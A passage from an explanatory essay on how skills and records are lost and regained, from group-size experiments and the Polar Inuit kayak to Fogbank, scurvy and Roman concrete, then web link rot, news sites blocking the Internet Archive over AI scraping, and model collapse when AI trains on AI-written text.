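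Their main theoretical objection is that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents. In simulations of this kind of learning, population size made no difference to skill.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already covered the case where learners sometimes copy their parents. If learners copy the best person a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, Henrich's whole formula is multiplied by *p*. Skills then change more slowly, but the number of learners needed to maintain them stays the same.

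That result holds only if children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. Suppose they lost as much as they do when copying an expert, and did half of their learning from parents. A skill with a difficulty of 8 would then need about 2.8 million learners instead of 1,670, so no small society could sustain it.

Henrich and colleagues' field evidence is a better reply. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learn elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from respected shamans. Studies of several other societies fit the same pattern, in which children learn the basics at home and later copy people outside the family who are clearly better. In a larger population, a learner is more likely to meet someone worth copying.

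They also explain how a small loss of knowledge can eliminate a whole technology. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless, and so does everything they know about arrows. They leave the defence of the Tasmanian example to a separate paper because, they say, "theoretically, little hinges on this single example".

### Experiments on group size

In 2013, Maxime Derex and his colleagues in France tested the idea with a computer game, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched demonstrations of how to draw a tool and then played 15 rounds. An arrowhead was simple to draw and earned a little. A fishing net was more complicated and earned more, but a mistake could leave the player with very little.

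Larger groups were much more likely to have someone still making nets at the end. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the last round. The last column of the table shows how many groups would be expected to give up nets if every player had that same chance.

| Group size | Number of groups | Groups that had given up nets | Expected from individual chances |
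|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The expected numbers are close to the real ones. A group of 16 kept the skill mainly because it had 16 chances for somebody to keep it, and there is little sign that its members learned any better. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, argued from the same data that larger groups did worse than they should have. Derex and colleagues found that individuals in larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They think larger groups protect a skill mainly through the extra chances. That is a reasonable view, and a work with many copies is safer than one with few for a similar reason.

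In a second test, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, varied the number of teachers. They ran two experiments, each with ten "generations" of participants who learned from the generation before. In the first, beginners had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software. Skill improved over the generations when participants could learn from five people, but not when they could learn from only one. In the second, the first generation was trained to be expert at tying knots. Skill then declined in both conditions, but faster with one teacher than with five. By the last generation of both experiments, every participant with five teachers did better than every participant with one.

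The result is clear, but the experiment tested something slightly different from Henrich's model, in which each learner picks one person to copy. In their review, *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, Derex and Mesoudi point out that participants in many such experiments could combine what they learned from several people. They count five experiments, from four research groups, that found a benefit from larger groups.

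Some experiments found no benefit from larger groups. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes and tried to make them fly further than earlier ones. The planes improved over the generations when each person had one earlier design to study, but not when they had two or four. The larger groups did produce some better planes, so good designs were available to copy. The researchers suspect that people couldn't keep so many designs in mind. More teachers may help only if learners have the time and attention to learn from them.

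### Evidence from real societies

Tests on real societies have given mixed results. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tools. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had only 19, fewer than the 22 on Tikopia, which had 1,500 people. Read (2012) denies that the Oceanic data support Henrich's model at all. With only ten societies, one or two unusual islands can strongly affect the result.

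Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found a similar relationship among 40 farming and herding societies. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones, even after the researchers allowed for the risk of food shortages. But Collard also criticizes the general theory. He and Vaesen count eight studies that considered population alongside at least one other possible cause. Only two, both on people who produced their own food, supported an effect of population. The studies of hunter-gatherers mostly found that toolkits were more elaborate where the environment was riskier.

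Henrich and colleagues object that several of those studies used the same data and that none measured how many people shared knowledge. Many of the hunter-gatherers lived in western North America, where groups traded widely and used shell money over large regions. Treating each group there as a separate population is like comparing the tools used in different American cities. The population counts are also doubtful. The critics' source gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts of California, while another source gives 3,900.

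This is a good defence of the theory, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can count how many people shared their knowledge in the distant past. Larger societies can also support full-time smiths and carpenters, who get more practice, so their better tools might have nothing to do with the number of people copying one another. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that the two sides are partly answering different questions. A risky environment gives people a reason to make elaborate tools, and population limits what they can sustain.

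Researchers have recently focused more on how people are connected. In the models that Derex and Mesoudi review, groups accumulate the most knowledge when they have moderate contact. With too little they lose skills, and with too much they all do things the same way and have fewer ideas to combine. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, from 2025, also cites evidence on both sides and theoretical work in which structure matters more than size. *The effect of habitat health and environmental change on cultural diversity*, a 2025 review of animal behaviour, reports that orangutans living in broken-up forest have fewer learned habits. In apes, however, the effect of losing teachers is hard to separate from the effect of losing forest.

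Forgetting may matter as much as faulty copying. *Use it or lose it*, a 2025 simulation, examined whether Neanderthals could have depended on wildfires to light their campfires. The simulated groups lost the practice more often than they kept it, and how quickly individuals forgot was critical. A skill that people need only occasionally is at risk even in a large population, because they can forget it between uses.

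Some islanders lost skills that were clearly still useful to them. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers wrote about the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, whose people must have arrived in seaworthy canoes but by his time had only bamboo rafts. The rafts were too flimsy to leave the local islands and useless for fishing. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes, but by the mid-nineteenth century those on the largest island were gradually relearning how, though their new canoes were still cruder than the old ones. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence isn't detailed enough to show which explanation for these losses is right.

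The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, another much-cited case, went without kayaks, bows and arrows, and fish spears for at least several decades. The usual explanation is that an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make them. But the explorer John Ross reported in 1818 that the Polar Inuit had no boats, so they had probably lost the kayak earlier. They also had very little wood, and a cold period may have left them with less open water for kayaks.

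The recovery is better documented than the loss. In the 1860s, a group of Inuit migrants from Baffin Island reached north-west Greenland and taught the Polar Inuit to make and use kayaks again. The Polar Inuit, a community of perhaps 200 people, had lived beside the sea for decades without reinventing the kayak. They needed no written record to relearn the skill, and picked it up readily from people whose own tradition had not been interrupted.

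### What written instructions leave out

When no practitioners remain, people have to work from documents and objects. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* describes an experiment that compared these sources with a live teacher. Some participants saw only a finished knot, some also had illustrated instructions, and some worked with someone who had mastered it. The finished example was enough for a simple knot, but participants needed the teacher for a complex one.

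Trained scientists have the same difficulty. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian laboratory had published the design, and the British physicists were experts in related equipment, but Collins found that no team got the laser working from written sources alone. Every successful team had contact with someone who had already built one. Contact with a go-between who knew all about the laser but hadn't built one wasn't enough.

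One important detail was that certain electrical leads had to be short. People who copied the layout of a working laser kept them short without knowing that it mattered, but those who worked from a circuit diagram often made them too long, because a diagram shows which parts are connected but not how far apart they are.

Collins later described an even longer failure. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone strikes it, and for about twenty years nobody in the West could match their results. A team in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after the two groups had visited each other. The crystal hung from a fine thread that had to be lightly greased, which one of the Russians did by running the thread along the side of his nose.

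In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons. They argued that documents do not hold all the knowledge needed to build a bomb, and that people overlook this when they say the bomb cannot be uninvented. The weapons designers they interviewed stressed judgement that took years of practice to acquire. In the early weapons programmes, even countries that had information from an earlier programme, or scientists who had worked on one, had to work out a great deal for themselves. If every designer retired without training a successor, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the archives intact.

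MacKenzie and Spinardi didn't think such a loss would be permanent. The later generation would know that the weapons could be built, which the first designers did not, and it would have better computers and instruments. But they argued that without practitioners, the documents would save less time than people assume. Nobody has tested this on a whole weapons programme, but the United States accidentally ran a small version of the test with a single material.

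### Skills regained by fresh experiment

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material that the United States made for some of its nuclear warheads until 1989. Around 2000, the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more of it. By then the old facility was gone, the staff had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by government auditors. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as closely as they could, but the product wasn't right. The problem added about a year and tens of millions of dollars to the programme.

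Los Alamos National Laboratory published an account of the solution the same year. The original raw material had contained an impurity that the product needed, which modern suppliers removed by purifying the material more thoroughly. The earlier workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down or taught it to anyone. Even complete records and a full staff of veterans might not have prevented the failure.

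For centuries, smiths in the Middle East forged Damascus steel blades, which had a rippled surface pattern, from steel made in India. They stopped producing good ones by about the early nineteenth century, and many later smiths tried and failed to copy them. In the 1990s, the metallurgist John Verhoeven and the bladesmith Alfred Pendray made convincing blades after years of trials. They found that the pattern depended on traces of elements such as vanadium in the ore. They suggested that the original smiths lost the technique when ore from the right mines ran out, because the methods they had been taught no longer produced the pattern.

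In both cases people had samples of the original product, so they could compare each attempt with a real piece and tell whether they were getting closer.

The treatment for scurvy shows how people can lose knowledge that is in print and in use. Scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sick sailors a different treatment, and the pair who got oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

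In the 1860s the Royal Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. People used the two names loosely and assumed the fruits prevented scurvy equally well, perhaps because both are sour. Lime juice has much less vitamin C, and the navy's methods of preparing and storing it destroyed some of what it had. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages short enough that scurvy was rare. Then a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76 had a serious outbreak despite carrying lime juice, and some doctors concluded that the juice had never been the real cure. By the time of Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, in 1901, a leading theory was that tainted meat caused scurvy.

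Lind's book was still available throughout this period, but doctors didn't trust it because their own experience seemed to contradict it, and nobody knew what in the fruit cured scurvy. The answer came from new experiments. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, were studying a different disease when they found that guinea pigs fed on grain developed scurvy. Guinea pigs are among the few animals that, like humans, can't make their own vitamin C. The discovery let researchers test foods quickly, and around 1918 a team in London showed that lime juice was far weaker than lemon juice. Chemists identified the vitamin in 1932. Since then, people have been able to replace one fruit with another without losing the cure, because they can measure the vitamin C in each.

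### Skills partly regained from documents

Documents work best for knowledge that people can put fully into words or symbols. About 1570 the Italian mathematician Rafael Bombelli studied a Greek manuscript of Diophantus's *Arithmetica* in the Vatican and included 143 of its problems in his own book on algebra. No living teacher connected him to Diophantus. But Bombelli was already an excellent algebraist, so he had most of the skill he needed to use the manuscript.

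Documents have helped people recover good approximations of lost physical skills. No wreck of a trireme, the main warship of classical Athens, has been found. In the 1980s the classicist John Morrison and the naval architect John Coates designed a reconstruction from ancient texts, carvings and the ruins of ship sheds. The Greek navy launched it in 1987 as the *Olympias*. Rowed by 170 volunteers, it reached about nine knots in short bursts, which showed that three levels of rowers could work.

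Over longer distances, the reconstructed trireme *Olympias* was slower than the ancient ships seem to have been. Xenophon describes a voyage that a trireme could row in a long day, which implies an average of seven or eight knots. The *Olympias* fell short partly because its rowers were cramped. Vitruvius, a Roman writer on architecture, gives the distance between oars as two cubits, and the designers chose a short cubit of about 44 centimetres. Later evidence suggests a cubit of about 49 centimetres, which would have given each rower a longer stroke. The text had preserved the number correctly, but its readers no longer knew for certain how long the unit was.

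Vitruvius described how to make concrete from lime and volcanic ash, and his book survived the Middle Ages. But builders in western Europe made little use of it for centuries after the fall of Rome, because the large state projects that called for it had ended and most builders lived far from suitable ash. In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton needed a mortar that would set under water for the Eddystone lighthouse. He knew about the Roman materials, but he also tested many kinds of limestone and found that those containing clay worked best. Modern cement developed more from experiments like his than from Vitruvius's recipe.

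Researchers are still working out how the Romans made concrete. Vitruvius tells builders to mix lime with water before adding it to the other ingredients. In 2023 a team led by Admir Masic, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that Roman builders often added the lime dry and hot. This left small white lumps in the concrete. When water enters a crack, the lumps can dissolve and then fill it. The team made concrete this way, cracked it and ran water through it, and the cracks sealed within two weeks. In 2025 the researchers reported piles of the dry mixture at a building site in Pompeii that workers had abandoned when Vesuvius erupted. Vitruvius either described a different practice or left out a step, and researchers could discover the difference only from the physical remains.

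The reputation of Roman concrete is also partly due to survivorship bias. The Pantheon is still standing after nineteen centuries, but badly made Roman buildings fell down long ago, so they are left out of comparisons with modern buildings.

An object can sometimes help restore a skill more than a text can. Henrich and colleagues mention a weaving technique from Tonga that impressed Captain Cook's expedition in the eighteenth century and disappeared after European contact. A tattered specimen turned up in a museum collection, and weavers have begun to reconstruct the method from it. The specimen was much easier for them to interpret because they already knew other ways to weave.

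### Skills nobody has regained

Greek fire, a weapon that the Byzantine navy sprayed at enemy ships from the seventh century onward, is the best-known technique that remains lost. The government kept it secret, and in the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son never to share it with foreigners. Secrecy kept it from enemies but also limited the number of people who could pass it on. The Byzantines seem to have stopped using it by about 1200, and no reliable recipe survives.

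In 2002 the historian John Haldon and his colleagues built a projector for Greek fire that produced effects much like those in the Byzantine descriptions. They may have come close to the original, but no sample of Greek fire exists, so no one could confirm even an exact reconstruction. Smiths copying Damascus steel, by contrast, can compare their work with an old blade.

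## How fast does the digital record disappear?

Many digital records disappear within a few years, although they should be much safer than manuscripts or unwritten skills because anyone can copy a file perfectly in seconds for almost nothing. About a quarter of the web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were gone by October 2023, usually because somebody had removed them from a site that still worked. Obsolete file formats, a major worry for librarians in the 1990s, have caused less loss than many people expected. AI has added a new danger, because hundreds of news sites are trying to block the web's main archive to keep their text from AI companies.

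People lose digital records in four ways:

1. The medium decays or breaks, as when a hard drive fails.
2. The format becomes obsolete, so the file is intact but no available program or machine can read it.
3. The host removes the record or shuts down.
4. Nobody copies the record in time, because nobody has the permission or the money.

Failing hardware is the easiest of these problems to solve. The storage company Backblaze reported that about 1.6% of its hard drives failed in 2024, but it spreads each file over many drives and can rebuild the file when one breaks. An organisation that keeps everything in one building has no such protection. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. Officials said the system had been too large to back up elsewhere.

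Careless hosting can destroy large digital collections. In 2019 the social network Myspace admitted that it had lost years of its users' music, perhaps 50 million songs, while moving files to new servers. Roughly 1% reappeared because researchers had downloaded about 490,000 songs for a study years earlier.

### Vanished web pages

*When Online Content Disappears*, a 2024 Pew Research Center study, found that a quarter of the web pages it sampled were gone by October 2023. The researchers took just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of web snapshots, with about 90,000 for each year from 2013 to 2023. Of the whole sample, 16% had disappeared from sites that still worked, and another 9% had disappeared along with the entire site. Among pages from 2013, 38% were gone. These figures are cautious, because the researchers counted a page as gone only if it returned one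 of nine definite error codes, and did not count pages whose content had changed.

Web pages seem most likely to disappear when they are new. Pages from 2013 disappeared at an average rate of nearly 5% a year, while about a fifth of those from 2021 were gone within two years, which is more than 10% a year. Part of the difference may be that more recent pages are less durable. Medieval romances were also most at risk when they were new, because they had few copies, and a web page may never get a second copy.

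Social media posts disappear even faster. Pew followed nearly 5 million tweets from spring 2023, and 18% were no longer public by mid-June, including nearly half of those in Turkish. Turkey held a presidential election that May, so historians have already lost a lot of evidence about it.

Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, found much heavier losses. Of 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, first saved between 1996 and 2021, only 35% still worked in 2023. Even among those first saved from 2012 onward, about 60% had stopped working. Part of the gap between the two studies exists because Garg's team counted time-outs and temporary server errors as dead pages. The samples also came from different collections.

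In preliminary results, the median life of a web page was 2.3 years, but this figure excludes pages that are still online, however old they are. The results are more useful for comparing kinds of page. Among pages that had disappeared, home pages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and pages deeper inside a site 1.3 years.

When a web page disappears, readers can no longer check what other people wrote about it. Pew found that 54% of English Wikipedia pages had at least one dead link in their references. In an earlier study of The New York Times, published in Columbia Journalism Review, 53% of the articles that linked to specific pages had at least one dead link.

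A page that has left the live web isn't lost if somebody saved it. The computer scientist David Rosenthal, who helped found LOCKSS, a preservation system for libraries, complained in *Pew Research On Link Rot* (2024), on DSHR's Blog, that Pew had ignored decades of work on web archiving. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine lets people view old versions of pages, and it holds more than a trillion snapshots. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) compared it with all 5.4 million addresses in Pew's data, including links from news, government and Wikipedia pages:

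| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in the Wayback Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Still online | 56% | 18% |
| Gone from the live web | 16% | about 10% |

The Wayback Machine therefore had about three fifths of the missing pages. The article's summary wrongly gives this figure as 15%, which is the share of all pages. Three fifths is probably too high for the whole web, because the Wayback Machine has absorbed recent data from Common Crawl, the same collection Pew sampled, and so appears to have saved nearly everything from the last few years. It had only about 38% of the missing pages from 2013.

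### Scholarly articles and research data

Scholars have tried harder than most people to make their work permanent. Most journal articles now have a DOI, an identifier that should lead readers to the article even if it moves to another website. But a DOI can't lead readers to an article that nobody has kept.

Eve (2024), in *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, compared a random sample of 7.4 million DOIs with the holdings of several preservation archives. He found 58% of the works in at least one archive and 28% in none. He excluded the other 14%, which were too recent, weren't journal articles or lacked a usable date. Almost a third of the articles he could assess had no confirmed backup. Many of these are presumably still on their publishers' websites, and others may be in university repositories, which he didn't check. But if a small publisher closes, its articles may disappear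 with its website.

Links to university repositories also break. Macgregor and Davidson (2026), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion*, found that more than a fifth of European repositories were no longer at their original addresses. About 12,000 scholarly works cite or use material at those addresses. Some of these repositories, which the study calls zombies, have reopened at new addresses without redirecting visitors from the old ones. Their contents may still exist, but a reader who follows an old citation won't find them. Macgregor and Davidson also cite a 2016 study which found that more than 75% of the web pages scholars had referred to had since changed. In those cases the link works, but the page may no longer support the claim it was cited for.

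The loss of raw data is harder to notice, because the published article stays in the library. For *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age* (2014), Timothy Vines and colleagues requested the data behind 516 biology papers from 1991 to 2011 that used measurements of plants or animals. They obtained about a fifth of the data sets. Where authors said what had happened to their data, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% with each year of the paper's age.

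A 17% yearly fall in the odds that a data set still exists does not mean that 17% of data sets disappear each year. If nine in ten exist at first, the odds are 9 to 1. After ten years the odds are 9 × 0.83¹⁰, or about 1.4 to 1, so 58% remain. After twenty years 18% remain. The odds of finding a working email address for one of the main authors also fell, by 7% a year. Some researchers still had their data on Zip disks, a storage medium of the 1990s, but no longer had a drive to read them.

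### Can people still open old files?

The computer scientist Jeff Rothenberg joked that digital information lasts forever, "or five years, whichever comes first". In *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Documents*, a warning published in *Scientific American* in 1995, he imagined his grandchildren finding a compact disc in an attic in 2045, with a letter saying it held the key to his fortune. They would need a working drive to read the disc and a program to interpret the file, because the same string of ones and zeros could stand for text, a picture or a sound.

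The BBC Domesday Project soon became the standard example of digital loss. In 1986, to mark 900 years since William the Conqueror's survey of England, the BBC published a new survey of British life on two laserdiscs. About a million people contributed, many of them schoolchildren. Reading the discs required a particular computer and a special player, which were so expensive that few schools bought them. By 2002 hardly any working equipment remained, but visitors to the National Archives could still see the original Domesday Book.

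People have two main ways of keeping such records usable. The first is migration, or converting a file to a newer format, such as turning an old word-processor document into a PDF. The new file is easy to open, but the conversion can lose formulas, layout or interactive features. If each conversion kept 98% of a document's features, only about 82% would remain after ten conversions. Archivists can prevent these losses from accumulating by keeping the original and converting from it each time.

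Emulation leaves the file unchanged and uses a program, called an emulator, to make a modern computer behave like an older one so that the original software can run. One emulator can serve every file made for the older machine, and it preserves how programs looked and responded. But users also need a copy of the old software, the legal right to run it and some idea of how it worked, and somebody must keep adapting the emulator to new computers.

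Researchers at the universities of Leeds and Michigan built an emulator for the Domesday discs in 2002. A programmer, Adrian Pearce, extracted much of the material and put it on a website, which went offline after he died in 2008. The BBC published a web version in 2011 and closed it in 2018, though the National Archives kept a copy. Specialists had solved the format problem fairly quickly, but the discs' contents then disappeared from the live web twice because nobody kept the websites running.

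Rosenthal has argued since 2007 that Rothenberg's fears apply to the years before the web. In the 1980s, people mostly made files for their own use with one company's program, and the company could change the format to sell upgrades. On the web, people publish files for strangers with all kinds of computers, so a format that only some of them can open won't become popular. Once a format is popular, any company that stops supporting it annoys millions of users. Volunteers also write free programs to read the common formats, and anyone can keep the code.

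The best test supports him. In *Formats over Time* (2012), Andrew Jackson of the British Library examined 2.5 billion files collected from the UK web between 1996 and 2010. He found that obsolete formats were rare and that wide use seemed to keep formats stable.

Volunteers and the Internet Archive have kept Flash works playable even though Adobe ended support for Flash in December 2020. Flash had run countless games and animations on the web, and by the time support ended, volunteers were already building an emulator called Ruffle, which the Archive was using. Flash was popular enough for people to do this work unpaid. The formats used by a discontinued laboratory instrument or design program may not attract such volunteers, and Eve still called format obsolescence a "very real threat" on an LSE blog (2024). Rothenberg was therefore right about unusual formats, but his warning is a poor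 guide to most of what people have published on the web.

### Why news sites are blocking the Internet Archive

Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (January 2026) reported that The Guardian, The New York Times, the Financial Times and others were blocking or limiting the Internet Archive's access to their articles because they feared that AI companies would take the articles from the archive.

Deck and Tameez checked 1,167 news websites for instructions in robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. They found 241 sites that disallowed at least one crawler they associated with the Internet Archive. About 80% of those sites belonged to a single company, USA Today Co. By May the count had risen to 382 sites, including 342 local news outlets in the United States (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*).

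Some of that rise came from the reporters checking more websites for more crawlers, rather than from new blocking. They also counted sites that named a crawler the Archive says it doesn't use. The total is therefore better evidence of what publishers want than of how many articles the Archive has missed. Still, it includes sites from five of the seven largest owners of American local newspapers. When one of these companies changes its policy, the Archive can lose access to dozens of towns' newspapers at once.

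Some publishers have gone further than robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore. The digital rights group EFF says The New York Times uses stronger technical blocks. The Guardian moved to filter its articles out of the Wayback Machine but left its home and topic pages there, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

Publishers mainly want to control who profits from their work. Many have blocked AI companies' crawlers, but those companies could get around the block by using free copies in the Internet Archive. Free copies could also reduce what AI companies will pay for licenses, such as the reported $20 million to $25 million a year that Amazon pays The New York Times. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, worries about smaller AI developers as well as the big ones. The Baltimore Banner is instead concerned that chatbots would cite its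 reporting improperly, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026).

The Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* calls these fears "unfounded". The Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages, watches for automated copying and blocks new patterns of abuse. Its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. Deck has said that none of the publishers he and Tameez spoke to could show that an AI company had taken their articles from the Wayback Machine.

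"Unfounded" is too strong, however, because the publishers have good reason to think that copying through the Archive is possible. In 2023 The Washington Post analysed C4, a large collection of web text that Google and Meta had used to train language models, and found the Wayback Machine's address among its 200 largest sources. In 2025 Reddit said it knew of AI companies that had scraped its posts from the Wayback Machine. Reddit then barred the Archive from most of its site, which Fortune (2026) compares to the newspapers' blocks. The publishers haven't shown, though, that such copying is costing them money.

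The harm to the historical record is easier to see. A newspaper can keep its own files, but an outside copy lets readers check whether it has quietly changed a story. Newspapers also lose material. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, says a senior researcher at The New York Times told him that the paper's staff had found material on the site that was missing from their own archives. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in New York State, told Deck and Tameez that he depends on the Archive for articles from local papers that have closed.

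As a possible compromise, the Archive could save articles now and keep them closed to the public for some years. Graham says he is talking to many publishers. The Archive is also helping newsrooms preserve their own work. With two journalism organisations, it trained 33 outlets in December 2025 and aims to reach 300 by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Preservation by newsrooms would protect articles from accidents but not from an owner who wants to delete them.

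### AI crawlers at libraries and museums

AI companies' demand for text also strains institutions that want to share their collections. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025), the GLAM-E Lab, a research project on open collections, surveyed 43 libraries, museums, archives and similar organisations. Thirty-nine had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those blamed crawlers gathering data for AI. Some noticed the crawlers only when their websites stopped working.

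The Confederation of Open Access Repositories surveyed 66 repositories the same year. More than 90% reported aggressive crawlers, usually more than once a week, and many had suffered slowdowns or outages. Institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer either survey, so the results are good evidence that the problem is widespread but not of what share of all institutions it affects. Respondents also couldn't always tell who had sent a crawler, because many crawlers are disguised as ordinary visitors.

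Crawlers are expensive to serve partly because they request every page, including those that people rarely read. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that automated programs made up about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, so the foundation keeps copies of those pages close to its readers. Its central servers must fetch an obscure page each time a crawler requests it. A small museum with a large collection of rarely viewed items has the same problem, with much less money to deal with it.

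Museums and libraries can defend themselves by blocking whole networks, requiring a login or making each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle, but each of these measures can also stop a web archive's crawler. In The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, calls the Internet Archive and Common Crawl the "good guys" and thinks they are becoming collateral damage.

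### Reliance on one archive

Access to much of the vanished web depends on the Internet Archive. When the Archive checked Pew's addresses, it found that 16% of the pages had gone from the live web but were still in its Wayback Machine. If the Wayback Machine failed, the share of pages that nobody could reach would rise from about 10% to about 26%, or less if smaller archives hold some of them.

A single attack or court case could affect a great many of the Internet Archive's records. In September 2024, the Archive lost its appeal in a copyright case over lending scanned books, and it removed about 500,000 titles from its lending library because of the lawsuit. The next month, attackers stole data from 31 million user accounts and forced its services offline for days. Neither event destroyed the Wayback Machine's collection.

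Somebody could also mislead readers without changing the stored files. DSHR's Blog describes research by Ada Lerner and colleagues, who found four ways to make archived pages look different from the originals in a reader's browser. A second, independent archive would let readers compare versions.

National libraries also run web archives, but these don't remove the risk. A cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023 left the UK Web Archive unavailable to the public for more than a year. Much of the web is also hard for any archive to copy. The Internet Archive lists paywalls, login pages and sites that depend heavily on scripts among the obstacles. Clifford Lynch, a leading figure in digital libraries, warned in 2022 that talk of "web archiving" encourages a "dangerous complacency", according to DSHR's Blog.

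The Archive's own crawling can also fail. Between May and October 2025, before the reports of newspapers blocking it, the number of its snapshots of 100 news sites' home pages fell by 87%. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*, linked the fall to a breakdown in some of its archiving projects. A news home page can change many times a day, and the Archive can't save a version after editors have replaced it.

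## Does training AI on AI-written text remove rare knowledge?

It can, if each new AI model learns only from text that earlier models wrote. In experiments that train models this way, unusual wordings and details tend to disappear first, and the models also get worse overall. Researchers call this model collapse. Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents most of the overall decline, though it protects rare details less reliably. Nobody has shown that a widely used model has collapsed.

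Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and AI now writes a lot of that text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the collection that Pew used to study vanished pages. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. They corrected for false alarms using pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. The 24% includes human articles that somebody polished with AI, so it probably overstates how much of the web's content originated with AI.

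### How a rare fact disappears

Imagine a perfect model that learns from 10,000 documents, only one of which mentions a certain fact. The model then writes 10,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of mentioning the fact. The chance that none of them does is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If the next model learns only from the new documents, neither it nor any later model in the same line can learn a fact that is missing from them. A fact that does survive usually appears in only one or two documents, so it is at risk again in the next round. The table shows how the risk builds up.

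| Documents that mention the fact at the start | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 2 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

A fact's risk of disappearing depends on how many documents mention it, not on the total amount of text. A fact in one document out of 10 billion has the same 37% chance of disappearing when the model writes another 10 billion.

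This is drift, and rare facts are as vulnerable to it as new romances were in the simulations of medieval copying. If drift continued forever, every document would end up the same, but with a lot of text this would take extremely long. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Position* that developers could train trillions of models on the amount of text now available before they noticed the start of this collapse. The rarest facts would disappear much sooner, as the table shows.

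Real models also lose information because they are imperfect learners. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources of error besides sampling. One is limited capacity, which forces a model to simplify. For instance, a model that can only fit a single hump to data in two separate clusters may put much of its probability in the gap between them, where there were no data. The other is the training procedure, which may favour some patterns over others however much text the model processes. Each model trained on the previous one's output picks up its errors and adds new ones.

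The way a model generates text can also remove rare wordings. With one common setting, the model picks each word only from the most likely candidates, which together make up 95% of the probability. Under pure drift, a rare wording can spread by chance, but this rule selects against it every time.

### The first experiments

Shumailov's team made the idea of model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They took a small language model from Meta, with 125 million adjustable numbers, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a continuation of each passage in the collection, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that artificial collection and repeated the process for several rounds.

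The researchers measured the damage by how well each model predicted real Wikipedia text. They used the usual score, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when the models no longer had access to the original articles. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of those articles each time, the models got only slightly worse.

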